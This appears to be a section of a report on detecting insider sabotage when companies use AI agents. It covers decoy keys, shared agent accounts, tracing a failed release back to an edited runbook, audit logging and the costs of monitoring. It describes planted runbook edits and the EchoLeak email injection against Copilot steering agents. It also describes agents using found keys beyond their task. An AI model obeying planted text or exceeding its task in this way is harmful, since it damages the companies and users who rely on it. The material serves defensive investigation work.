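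Colleagues sometimes know things that no log contains, such as a threat made over lunch, and their reports are just as useful when a company uses agents. Companies should also make it easy to report a strange page or result, because an employee can say that the server number in a runbook looks wrong without accusing anyone.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, account or key that nobody needs for real work, so any use of it is worth investigating. Decoys can therefore produce far fewer false alarms than anomaly scores. Suppose a decoy catches only one of the five malicious employees, and one innocent person also uses it by accident. Half of those flagged would be malicious, compared with 4% of those flagged by the test that catches nearly all five.

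Decoy files work less well when agents have access to them. An agent that searches a whole shared drive may open the decoy along with everything else, and its user may never know. A decoy key is better because it sets off the alarm only when a person or agent tries to use it.

Even then, agents sometimes use keys they find while trying to finish a task, so the alarm may not mean anyone had bad intentions. A company can learn more by putting a different fake key in each location. The key an agent tries then shows which page or repository the agent found it in, and the investigator can check whether nearby text contains instructions to use it.

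Decoys are mainly useful against people looking for something to steal. An insider who changes one familiar page has no reason to access them.

The table shows how these signals change when the actor is an agent.

| Signal | When a person acts | When an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute or dismissal | Weak evidence of risk | Applies only to the people who instruct it or edit what it reads |
| Unusual working hours | Weak evidence | Almost none, since agents can run at any hour |
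| Access unlike that of close colleagues | Useful against snooping | Needs another comparison, such as earlier runs of the same task |
| Opening a decoy file | Worth a question | Often just a broad search |
| Using a decoy key | Strong evidence of misuse | Shows that the agent exceeded its task, but not why |
| Tool call unrelated to the request | Rarely applies | Useful sign of a planted instruction |

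### One agent account, many users

Suppose 200 engineers send requests to a deployment agent through one shared account. If the production log records only the account's name, an investigator who finds a harmful release cannot tell from the log which of the 200 engineers requested it.

The shared account also undermines anomaly detection. Its 200 users work in many systems at all hours, so very little of its activity will look unusual. The software also cannot add up one person's odd requests over a week, because it cannot identify who made each request. Facade does not cover AI agents or other service accounts, because it evaluates people by their ties to coworkers, such as meetings and managers, which agents do not have.

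Giving the agent its own account does not show who requested an action if the same 200 people can still use the agent, so the record of each action also needs the requester's name. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what an investigator needs after an attack on an agent. The list includes the identity used for each tool call and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent who started the task. Tallam criticises software that checks only the latest caller, and such software would lose this chain.

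Even with a complete record of who made each request, an investigator can blame the wrong person. For example, an engineer's agent may have followed a false line in a runbook, so the investigator also has to find out who wrote that line.

### From a bad release back to an edit

Return to the runbook in which someone changed the minimum number of servers from 20 to 2. Suppose that nothing stopped the release and the site has failed. An investigator could work backward as follows:

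1. The production log contains the deployment command, including the minimum of 2, along with the agent's account and a session number.
2. The session record names the engineer who started the session. Her request mentions version 4.2 but no number of servers.
3. The investigator searches everything that was in the model's context before the command. The instruction to keep at least 2 servers up appears only in a passage from the runbook.
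4. The retrieval record gives the version of the page that the agent read. The investigator can open that version even if someone has since corrected the page.
5. The wiki's history shows which edit changed 20 to 2, when it happened and which account made it.
6. Login and device records help to establish who was using that account. If it belongs to another agent, the investigator returns to step 2 with that agent's session.

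The third step is the hardest. *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains that an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. An unusual value that appears in only one place is good evidence of where the agent got it, but a common value such as 2 may have come from any of several documents.

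The model's written reasoning may mention the runbook, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) warns that such reasoning does not always match how the model reached its decision. A better check is to replay the session with the original page and with the altered one. If the agent sets the minimum to 2 in 19 of 20 replays with the altered page and in none of 20 with the original, the edit very likely caused the failure. The replays need the same model version and settings, and there must be many of them because agents' behaviour varies.

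Some cases will remain uncertain. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, the open-source agent the attacker installed on Cline users' machines. Investigators can often reconstruct the path from a user's request to a tool call, but OpenClaw does not store the exact context the model received. The paper therefore includes "indeterminate" among its categories for the origin of an action, alongside actions the user requested, actions based on an ambiguous request and actions the agent started itself.

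Software can do part of the tracing. *AgentTracer* (2026) maps how each tool call depended on earlier ones and compares the agent's behaviour with what the user wanted. In a test on 100 recorded attacks, it located the planted text 24% more accurately than Codex and 25% more accurately than OpenClaw, which both worked from the raw logs. The attacks averaged only four tool calls and used planted instructions. A planted false fact would probably be harder to trace this way, because the agent would still be doing what its user asked.

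An AI investigator can also name the right source without evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes an audit that checks the sources cited in a finding against identifiers in the saved log. A company should require at least this check before it accuses anyone.

Even an accurate trace identifies only an account, which someone else may have been using. In six of the 46 sabotage cases, the insider used a coworker's account.

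### Records that must exist beforehand

Investigators cannot recreate most of this evidence after an incident. The table lists the most important records recommended by Pustozerova et al. and by Ezell et al., along with the edit history that step 5 requires.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Person who started each session, and each handover between agents | Who asked for the action |
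| Each tool call, with its settings, result and the identity used | What the agent did, and with whose authority |
| The model's context, with the source and version of each item | Which text could have influenced the action |
| Everything the agent read from or wrote to memory | Whether the cause lies in an earlier session |
| Edit history of shared pages | Which account changed the text |
| Model version, harness and settings | How to replay the session |

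EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can remain unknown without such records. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model mistook the email's hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures might need different fixes.

Companies also have to keep the records long enough. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, although the EU has postponed its requirements for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the law does not specify which fields to log for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. They also warn that the six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack carried out in small steps. The state IT manager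 who disabled a security alert, for example, went on altering data for more than two years.

Many AI developers keep data for less time than that. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A company that depends on its supplier's logs may find them already deleted.

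The insider may also be the administrator who controls the logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes audit records that reveal tampering and link retrieved text to the actions that followed. To reveal tampering, software can include in each log entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that a changed entry no longer matches the code that follows it. The company also needs to store some of these codes where the administrator cannot reach them, or the administrator could change an entry and recalculate all the later codes. This method can detect changes to existing records, but it cannot recover information that was never recorded.

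### The costs of monitoring

Full records of agent sessions also contain detailed information about employees. A saved prompt might contain a customer's personal details, a complaint about a manager or a question someone was embarrassed to ask a colleague. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that extensive logging can conflict with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. The logs are also a valuable target for thieves.

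A company can make monitoring less intrusive and still be able to trace an agent's action to a person. For routine sessions, it could log the names and version numbers of wiki pages instead of copying their text, as long as the wiki keeps old versions. It could save the full context only for sessions that can deploy software or change permissions. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. They also recommend anonymised user identifiers. A company could allow investigators to link an identifier to a name only when there has been a specific incident.

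Wrongful suspicion is harder to prevent, because most alerts from a general screen will concern innocent people. The National Research Council warns that such screening can damage careers, lower morale and discourage good people from applying. Screening can also create false confidence if managers relax other controls because everyone has passed. With agents, suspicion is likely to fall first on the person who made the request, because that person's name is the easiest to find. The Kelley case showed that investigators should establish what caused the harm before examining anyone's history.

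Monitoring could also deepen the grievance it is supposed to detect. Flynn and colleagues warn that loyal employees may feel distrusted when their employer watches them more closely around a dismissal or resignation. CERT's MERIT model describes how punishment can also deepen a grievance. But Flynn and colleagues expect that employees who know about the monitoring may be less likely to attack. Their cases cannot show which effect is stronger, because the analysis did not include similar employees who were not monitored.

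The financial benefit is uncertain too. Attacks that occurred close to a departure cost an average of $18,500, compared with $278,000 for all sabotage cases. These averages come from few cases, but Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures could cost more than the sabotage they prevent.

Employers can avoid some of the resentment by treating everyone alike. They could review every change to a setting that agents follow, no matter who makes it, and run the same access checks whenever anyone leaves.
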